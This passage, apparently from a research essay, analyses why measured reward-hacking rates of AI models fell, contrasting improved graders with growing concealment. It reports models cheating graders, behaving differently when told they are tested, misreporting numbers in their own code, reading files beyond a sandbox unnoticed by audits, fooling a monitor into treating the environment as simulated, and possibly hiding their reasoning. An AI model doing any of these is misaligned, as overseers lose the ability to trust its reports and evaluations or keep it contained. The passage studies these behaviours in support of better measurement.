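The optimistic explanation for the falling rates is that the repairs work. Rewarded cheating was rare in every model measured, and the rate for Mythos 5.1 was about half that of the best earlier model. Rates of attempted cheating differed much less between models, as one would expect if graders had improved more than the models' inclination to cheat had weakened. Additional alignment training may also have helped, since Anthropic found that it reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task.

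Models' recognizing that they are being tested doesn't easily explain the low rates up to September 2026. In one environment where cheating was tempting, peralice added a line telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 percent of attempts without the line and 53 percent with it. Models also often reveal what they are doing. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating.

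The pessimistic explanation is that exploits have become harder to see. The same added line cut the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of the tempting environments, but it seemed to exploit weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. At first, peralice thought the grader had flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions by mistake, because the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. These tests took only a few days, and the added line may also have hinted that cheating was unwelcome, so the drop doesn't prove concealment.

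Other evidence suggests that the measurements miss some misbehavior. Anthropic reports that after an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files beyond its sandbox, a search of older records showed that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of the behavior in its security incidents. One of its newer monitors would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Penalizing a model for what its reasoning reveals can make misbehavior even harder to detect, since the model may learn to hide its reasoning and keep hacking.

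Models' awareness of being tested is also rising. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked this awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The post criticizes Anthropic for not estimating the size or direction of the effect on behavior.

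The published rates don't show which of the two explanations is right. If the judge caught all the rewarded cheating by earlier models but only half of that by Mythos 5.1, the true rate for Mythos 5.1 would be 0.12 percent, the same as for the best earlier model. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to run old and new models against both the original and the repaired graders, and plant known exploits to measure how many the judge misses for each model.
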